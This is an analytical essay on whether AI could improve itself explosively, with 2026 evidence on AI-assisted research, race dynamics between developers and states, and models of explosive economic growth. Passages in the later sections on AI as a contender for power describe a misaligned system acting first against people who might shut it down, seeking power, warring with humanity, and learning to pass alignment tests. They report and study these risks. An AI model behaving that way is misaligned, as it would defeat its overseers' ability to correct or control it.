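The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it far exceeds that of humans. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs far better evidence than its defenders have given.

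One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the growth equation already includes this effect, as β, and the question is whether the workforce grows fast enough to overcome it. Chips became about a million times as powerful over roughly the same period. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the workforce could have grown much more than 18-fold. An explosion is therefore compatible with ideas getting harder to find, but it may not happen, since software may have lower returns than chips.

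Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in ability. In chess, for example, programs have gained a roughly constant number of rating points per year. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this objection. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in points means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so believers in an explosion also can't show that intelligence will explode just by choosing a measure on which it does.

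Thorstad's other main reasons for doubt are physical limits and bottlenecks. Physical limits guarantee that growth will stop eventually, but they would make the world safer only if it stopped soon, and nobody knows how far current software is from the best possible. Bottlenecks are a stronger objection because they could take effect early. The most likely bottleneck is computing power, though the evidence for this is mixed.

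Thorstad's arguments are more convincing against decades of acceleration than against a short burst. But instability requires much less acceleration than Thorstad argues against. Three years of progress in a single year could upset a military balance or overwhelm a regulator, even if growth then slowed for the reasons Thorstad gives.

### The evidence from 2026

A year ago, sceptics could say that nobody had observed the loop. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that all attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after one or two cycles, and that people had made every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. El Louadi added that yearly spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU was a poor choice for this comparison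 because its maximum score is 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. The first two claims were stronger, but companies have since reported evidence against them.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

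OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) has figures for work that agents finish without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so some of the increase may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success rates also differ widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If agents get much faster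 at monitoring but stay poor at inference code, the inference code will become the bottleneck.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. El Louadi's claim that the important ideas come only from people may therefore already be out of date.

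Agents can be busy without speeding up AI progress, so METR's assessment of Anthropic is a useful check. METR's central estimate, as reported by The Rundown AI, is that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica reports that METR's researchers are confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, does not account for the acceleration. The estimate is lower, at 1.4 times, when it includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for this. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent improvement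 look too large, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

With a speed-up of 1.7 times, AI is contributing a lot to its own development, but returns may or may not be above 1. Finding out would take several more rounds of data on whether each better model raised the speed further or the effect levelled off. Checking AI's work could also become a bottleneck. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mistakes in AI research can be harder to find than mistakes in proofs, since testing an idea may take an expensive training run.

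### How good have the forecasts been?

When Todd scored recent forecasts, the biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, Todd wrote, AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem and had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, but expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected the METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

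*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years, looked extreme to many readers when it came out in 2025. So far, events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it described. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on output or employment.

Todd attributes the errors to uncertainty in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. Todd's own forecasts often assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one, and put too little weight on progress speeding up again. Forecasters now face a similar choice about the acceleration at Anthropic, and the recent record is a reason not to assume that it will fade. The record is weaker evidence for a full explosion, because most of these forecasts were about test scores and revenue, and none tested what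 happens when AI does all the research.

Company leaders, by contrast, had expected progress slightly too soon. Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. In September 2026 OpenAI reaffirmed its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months later. If that also took one to three times as long as predicted, the system would arrive between March 2028 and early 2031.

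## Small leads, racing and loss of control

If AI made research ten times as fast, a lead of a few months, which matters little today, might become large enough for one company or state to dominate the rest. Fear of this could start a race in which developers neglect safety and lose control of the AI systems they build.

### What a lead is worth

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it could overpower all its rivals, including nuclear powers and any alliance they might form. It may never use the advantage, but everyone else depends on its restraint.

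Suppose two developers improve along the same path, one *t* months behind the other, and capability (the efficiency of AI software, as in the growth equation) doubles every *d* months. The leader is then 2^(*t*/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage, 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
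| 6 months | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

A leader is about 1.2 times as capable as a rival three months behind if capability doubles yearly, and 8 times as capable if it doubles monthly. The rival reaches each milestone three months late in both cases, but the same delay leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

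The advantage would also be temporary. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every month for a year and then stops at some limit, while the follower goes through the same explosion three months later. The leader is 8 times as capable from month 3 to month 12, and the follower catches up by month 15. A leader who expected this would have a reason to use the advantage early, and the follower would have a reason to stall.

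### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on leads comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

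Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its launch in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. The lag has therefore stayed at roughly two to six months, even though AI progress has sped up. If it stays there while progress keeps accelerating, the gap in capability will grow as the table shows.

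Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in hacking ability. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers tuned their models to the questions they could see.

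These figures may understate the lead of the top American companies, because Raschka could only compare released models. A company might have reached the same score months earlier with an unreleased model. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap between the two countries could be longer or shorter than the gap between their released models.

Leaders' estimates of their lead go out of date quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed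 Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks.

### From better AI to overwhelming power

An eightfold lead in research capacity falls far short of the power to defeat every other state. The leader would also have to keep its methods from rivals, have enough chips to use its software lead, and turn research into something that wins conflicts.

A rival could erase a software lead overnight by stealing a copy of the leader's model, whatever the doubling time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites some analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Imitation is slower but harder to prevent, since competitors can learn from a published result that a method works. Companies already guard against it; Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's assessment to protect "confidential information that could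 accelerate other AI developers".

A country that steals AI software still needs chips to run it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With the same software as the United States, China could do about a seventh as much AI work. If China's software were three months behind, the American advantage would be about 9-fold if software efficiency doubled every year and 58-fold if it doubled every month.

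But no single American company controls all those chips. A company with a quarter of the American total would have 18% of the world's supply, less than twice China's share. A government could pool the chips, but rivals would notice.

Manufacturing is the slowest part of getting a new weapon into use. An AI system might design a better missile in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build and test thousands of them. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes two Anthropic writers who say that self-improvement alone "does not suggest an immediate change in how industrial production occurs". The atomic bomb is a useful comparison, because the United States was the only country that had it for four years but never turned this lead into control over the Soviet Union. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, and Soviet spies stole enough of the design to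 help their country test a close copy in 1949.

Better AI would increase a state's power soonest through hacking, because hacking requires no factories. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A state with a six-month lead in such abilities could do great damage to a rival's economy. Disabling all of a nuclear power's forces at once would be far harder, and a state that tried and failed would face retaliation.

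On this evidence, a three-month lead probably wouldn't be decisive. It might be if progress were extremely fast for a year or more, the leader kept its secrets, and robots could build weapons quickly. Lasting access to more chips seems more likely to bring dominance than a short lead in software.

Open-weight models make such dominance less likely by helping followers stay close to the leader, but they also increase the number of people who could misuse AI or lose control of it. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and that its maker can't recall it.

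### Why rivals would race

A small lead can be destabilising even if it isn't decisive, because rivals have to guess how large it is and how it will be used. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when other states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. The same data centre could search for cures, repair a country's software or plan an attack on another country's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong.

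*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of how such a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

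The model also includes enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster. When *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each of the *n* teams chooses

*s* = μ/(*ne*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. A little more safety makes winning more valuable, but a team wins only one time in *n*, so this benefit shrinks as more teams join. The cost, a lower chance of winning, stays the same. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

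More information makes the race more dangerous. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the runner-up can work out how much safety it would have to give up to overtake the leader. The leader then chooses a safety level of only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in skill. The leader's average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), so the average safety level is μ/((*n* + 1)*e*), as long as the lead is too small to allow full safety. In this range, full information does exactly as much harm as adding one team. The chance of disaster in the examples rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

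More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but an extra team can make it slightly safer if each team knows only its own skill and enmity is very low. This is because the winner of a larger field tends to be more skilled, and so can take more care and still win.

The model assumes that the winner takes everything, but the evidence on theft, chips and factories makes that doubtful. It also treats all safety work as a delay, although some of it helps a company compete, since a company whose AI kept deleting customers' files would lose business. Still, the result about information suggests that openness alone may not calm a race. Publishing how close the competitors are could make them more reckless, unless it also helps them agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them.

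### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, tests this with two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage *r* to both players. The outcome depends on the size of *r* and on whether two attempts are more dangerous than one:

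| Damage *r* | If a second attempt doubles the damage | If a second attempt adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma: both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

The bottom right case is a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to do what the other does and both prefer the safer outcome. A second attempt would add no damage if, for example, self-improving AI were either always fatal or never fatal, no matter who built it. Conitzer compares the players to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other is no safer sitting in the dark.

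In a prisoner's dilemma, governments would need a way to enforce promises to hold back, because each side gains by breaking them. In a stag hunt, reassurance might be enough, because each side wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will.

Conitzer's examples leave out any extra loss from a rival's victory, which is what people who fear a decisive strategic advantage care about most. Take the case where *r* is 3/2 and a second attempt doubles the damage, and suppose that a player who holds back while the other goes ahead loses a further 1 by being dominated. A player whose rival has started now loses 2 by joining in and 2.5 by holding back. Starting is now the best reply to a rival who starts, although it was a bad idea for each player in the original game. Fear of domination can therefore cause a race that both sides think is more likely to hurt them than help.

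### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race between the United States and China. The first is that the United States could lose, since at most one side can win. The second is war, because a race would push states to automate military decisions and make them fear a sudden shift in power. The third, which they consider possibly the worst, is that people lose control of the AI.

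A race would make loss of control more likely. It would leave less time for safety research and draw money and people away from it. Its secrecy would make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety, or for the public to debate the risks. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

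Even careful developers can disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be 41%. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the people running them dismissed concerns about safety.

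In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. A state would race if it believed that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But its rival would believe this too, and so would have a reason to attack before the leader finished. Both sides would have a strong reason to take risks with safety. A government that won would hold so much power that its own courts and voters might not be able to restrain it. If superintelligence wouldn't bring such an advantage, states would have less reason to race.

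This argument works best if superintelligence would give the winner total dominance. The advantage might instead be large but limited, which could make it valuable enough to race for without being frightening enough to make a nuclear power attack. The danger of losing control would remain, because it doesn't depend on how much the winner could do to other states.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly for safety. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), because the leader could use some of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment. He argued that Washington could then set up international safety rules from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.

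*Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this with a model in which the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead when everyone can see who is ahead. But a three-month lead allows at most three months of extra safety work. If capability were doubling monthly, each month spent on that work would also halve the leader's remaining advantage in capability.

The American lead is also divided among competing companies. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were tied at 53 points on one widely used index. Kimi scored 55, and only another Anthropic model, at 58, was ahead of it. A company that stopped for three months to work on safety would probably fall behind its American competitors first. To use the national lead for safety, the government would have to slow down all the American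 companies together.

The US government has mostly favoured racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the administration's actions have been less consistent. It has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, even allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires using a lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the administration would do so.

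They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that this story has been promoted almost entirely by people and organisations tied to the United States. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that Chinese companies can follow closely and sell good models cheaply, but that isn't the same as a state trying to get superintelligence first. An American sprint might persuade Beijing to start its own.

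The case against racing is stronger for now, because the public lead is about three months and there is no clear sign of a Chinese sprint. The case for racing would be stronger if the lead were longer or if China were clearly going to race whatever the United States did. The balance could also change if Beijing began a secret national project, since American restraint would then do less to reduce the danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that even then the United States would benefit from sharing its safety research, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They compare this to the Cold War, when Americans gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

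### AI as a contender for power

The winner of a race gains power only if it controls the AI it has built. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Developers train systems partly by rewarding good behaviour, but a system can behave well in training for many reasons, and some of those could lead it to act badly elsewhere. Because more power and resources help with almost any goal, a misaligned system might come into conflict with people even if it has no hostility towards them.

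This would add another party to the struggle for power and create instability that no treaty between governments could fix by itself. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma between people and machines. People might fear that an AI system was about to become too strong to stop, while the system expected them to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to act first, even if both would rather cooperate.

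Faster progress makes this harder to prevent, because the people who check AI systems also lag behind the leaders. METR published its review of Anthropic's misalignment risk in October 2026, about three months after the July models it covered. With a three-month lag, the newest systems would be about 1.2 times as capable as the reviewed ones if capability doubles yearly, and 8 times as capable if it doubles monthly. AI could help reviewers work faster, but they would then need to know they could trust it.

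Keeping a person in charge of each decision may not be enough either. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail to a defendant whom an opaque program has labelled "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman system's endorsement of its successor. In the most extreme case, AI might think about the world in ways people can't follow, and Conitzer compares asking for human approval at that point to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

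Most conflicts of interest end in some kind of bargain, because war is costly to both sides. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, asks whether this would also be true of people and AI systems with roughly human-level power, and gives three reasons to worry:

- **Disagreement about strength.** People can't measure AI abilities well or see how the systems reach their decisions, so each side might expect to win.
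- **Shifting power.** An AI system that accepted a bargain today could demand a better one after its next improvement. People who foresaw this might prefer to fight while they were stronger.
- **No obvious limits.** Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians. AI systems may have neither, so the two sides would have less to exchange.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, and giving AI systems some stake in human institutions, perhaps even territory or citizenship. Better measurement might reduce the risk of war with AI, but in the model of racing teams it could make competition between developers more dangerous. The stake would have to be worth more to the AI systems than what they could take by force, and that becomes less likely as they get stronger.

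One objection is that AI systems have no government and might never act together. Goldstein replies that they could develop a government and wouldn't need one to fight something like a civil war. But the whole analysis applies only while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, because a system far more powerful than humanity would have little reason to bargain. The arguments for a negotiated peace therefore apply to the transition at most.

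Today's systems are much weaker than that. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's judgement of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

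The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The limited ability of AI models is a poor long-term safeguard, because AI research aims to remove those limits. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" between its first two reports, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models may also have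 learned in training to do well on the existing alignment tests. Cotra concludes that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

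## Explosive economic growth: the case for and against

Economists who study explosive growth often use a lower threshold than output doubling every year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive if the world's output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30% in a single year, so a recovery from a war or a slump doesn't count.

By that standard, normal growth is very slow. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. The fastest precedent that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China, which sustained about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%.

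| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2-fold |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6-fold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold |

Economic growth has sped up before. According to Robin Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump as large as the one from farming to industry would bring the doubling time below three months. But two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, so the case for an explosion depends mostly on whether a mechanism exists to cause one.

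### What changes when machines can replace workers

A standard equation for output is

Y = AL^αK^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. Erdil and Besiroglu set α at 0.7. If the number of workers stays fixed, doubling the capital raises output by only 23% (2^0.3), because the same people have to run twice as many machines. Investment alone can't keep growth going, and children take years to grow up and join the workforce.

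If AI and robots can do everything workers do, labor includes machines as well as people, and factories can produce more of it. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output, which doubles what people can invest in the next round. Output then grows at a steady percentage rate that no longer depends on population, even if nobody has a new idea.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's version of the model, that growth rate is proportional to *s*/*c*^0.7, where *s* is the share of output that people save and *c* is the cost of a machine that does one person's work. They estimate *c* at about $15,000, which gives growth of about 30% a year if people save 20% of output. If each machine cost $150,000, growth would be only 6%.

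The cost estimate is uncertain. It assumes that AI software will be as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. It also leaves out the cost of a robot body. High-end estimates of the brain's speed are ten times as large, which would bring the cost to $150,000. But the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold error in a little over eight years.

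Better ideas would make growth accelerate because every factory can copy a better process, whereas a machine can work in only one place at a time. Erdil and Besiroglu use Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, which imply that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%. Doubling the machines, the machine workers and the research would therefore eventually raise output to about 2.5 times its original level, and the next doubling would come sooner. Growth would still accelerate if scarce land, for example, meant that doubling the machines and machine workers alone raised output by only a little over 60%.

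Before the twentieth century, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. 80,000 Hours says growth has been steady for the past hundred years because population stopped growing in step with the economy, which ended this feedback. Machine workers would restart it, because higher output could be used to build more of them. For the same reason, Erdil and Besiroglu don't expect AI to resemble electricity or the car, which made workers more productive but didn't let anyone manufacture more workers.

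### Factories that build factories

The equation lumps bulldozers and bridges together as "capital". Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, instead works out what each industry physically needs from the others. The calculation uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another, and figures on the equipment and buildings each industry holds. It replaces workers with robots and chips. Binder applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

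Even without new technology, economic output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Robots and chips make up so little of total output that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the doubling time.

An automated economy would grow fast mostly because of reinvestment. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. Robots would remove that limit. Even if people consumed half of its output, an automated economy would double in size every 20 months.

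Building such an economy in the first place would take longer. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, because there would initially be few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

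Binder also expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which would be much faster than the present trend. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production has doubled about every three years on average, though some kinds of robot are growing much faster than others. The supply of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, or 30 times what manufacturers make now. Raising annual output from today's roughly 17,000 humanoids to 17 million would take ten doublings, or 30 years at the average pace. To do it in five years, manufacturers would have to double production every six months.

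Robot production might grow much faster if the robots were worth buying. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. 80,000 Hours points out that the world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and might make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. Robot production may be growing slowly mainly because no AI is good enough to control the robots. If so, the current trend is weak evidence of what would happen after AGI.

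Energy and land would limit growth eventually. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and buildings take up about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if energy and land use rose in proportion to output, output could grow roughly a hundredfold, which would take about 17 years at 30% a year. Cheap oil would run out much sooner. Binder estimates that switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

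### Growth while machines can do only some jobs

Full automation would not arrive all at once. Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model to study the period before it. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), replaces the number of workers in the output equation with a mix of tasks:

T = (∫T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of task *i* that people and machines do. People can do any task, but AI can do only those that developers have learned to automate. Because ρ is negative, doing more of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ), and the lower it is, the more a shortage of one task reduces output.

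In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary investment, chips, and research on chips and software. With more computing power, AI can do more tasks, and there are more AI workers to do them. This raises output, which pays for more computing power.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a summary of early results, puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early the acceleration came. With the default settings, growth could pass 20% when AI could do only 30% of tasks, and it passed 30% when AI could do 50% to 70%.

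They then added three assumptions that would slow growth. Companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors gave a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI took over could not move to others. Growth was still 12% by the time AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around the point of full automation.

Some of GATE's assumptions favour fast growth, namely that AI needs no robot body to do physical work and that enough computing power eventually makes every task automatable. The assumption that technology outside AI and computing never improves favours slower growth.

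The model's near-term predictions, which are easy to check, are poor. Its planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on all capital investment that year, less than 2% of that amount. The default settings also produce 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Investors may be far too cautious, but it is at least as likely that the model omits something they know about. Epoch AI advises against treating the outputs as precise predictions. The outputs are better evidence that growth could become very fast before full automation than of when that would happen.

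### Weak links

The main economic objection is that the tasks machines can't do could limit growth. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which this can happen even when automation is nearly complete. When machines make some goods very cheap, spending shifts towards whatever still needs people, which economists call a Baumol effect. The same model allows explosive growth if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

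Charles Jones calls the tasks that people still have to do "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and ten of them do a job that machines can't do but that every unit of output requires. Machines take over all the other work at no cost. If the other 90 workers can learn the remaining job, output rises tenfold, because 100 people now do what ten did. It can't rise further without more people, however good the machines become. If none of the 90 can learn the job, output doesn't rise at all.

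This limit of ten assumes fixed proportions, with no way to economise on the scarce job. In practice firms can often use more of something cheap to get by with less of something expensive. If a share *f* of tasks needs people, machines do the rest without limit and workers move freely, output rises by a factor of *f*^(−1/(1−σ)):

| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 5% of tasks need people | 10% need people | 25% need people |
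|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20-fold | 10-fold | 4-fold |
| 1/3 | 89-fold | 32-fold | 8-fold |
| 1/2 | 400-fold | 100-fold | 16-fold |

If the displaced workers can't move, the gains in the middle column shrink to nothing, about 3-fold and 10-fold.

The formula also helps to explain GATE's early acceleration. At the model's default σ of about 0.6, automating 30% of tasks could increase effective labour about 2.5-fold. If that happened within a few years, growth would be very fast for a while, even though people still did 70% of the tasks.

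Jones and Tonetti get much smaller gains in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They consider machines that do some kinds of work infinitely well while everything else stays the same. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so automating it perfectly would raise output by about 2% if σ is 1/2. They take cognitive work to be a third of output, and automating all of it perfectly would raise output by 18% if σ is 0.3, their preferred value.

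The second figure is so low partly because nobody changes jobs in that calculation. If all the cognitive workers moved into physical work and were as productive as the people already there, the same equation would give a gain of about 48%. Over ten years, that would add about four percentage points a year to growth, which would be an extraordinary boom but far short of an explosion. Automating cognitive work alone is therefore probably not enough for explosive growth, which would also need either robots or new ideas that make physical work much more productive.

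History gives the weak-link argument some support. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023, yet growth did not accelerate. Automation was still needed to keep growth at its usual rate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

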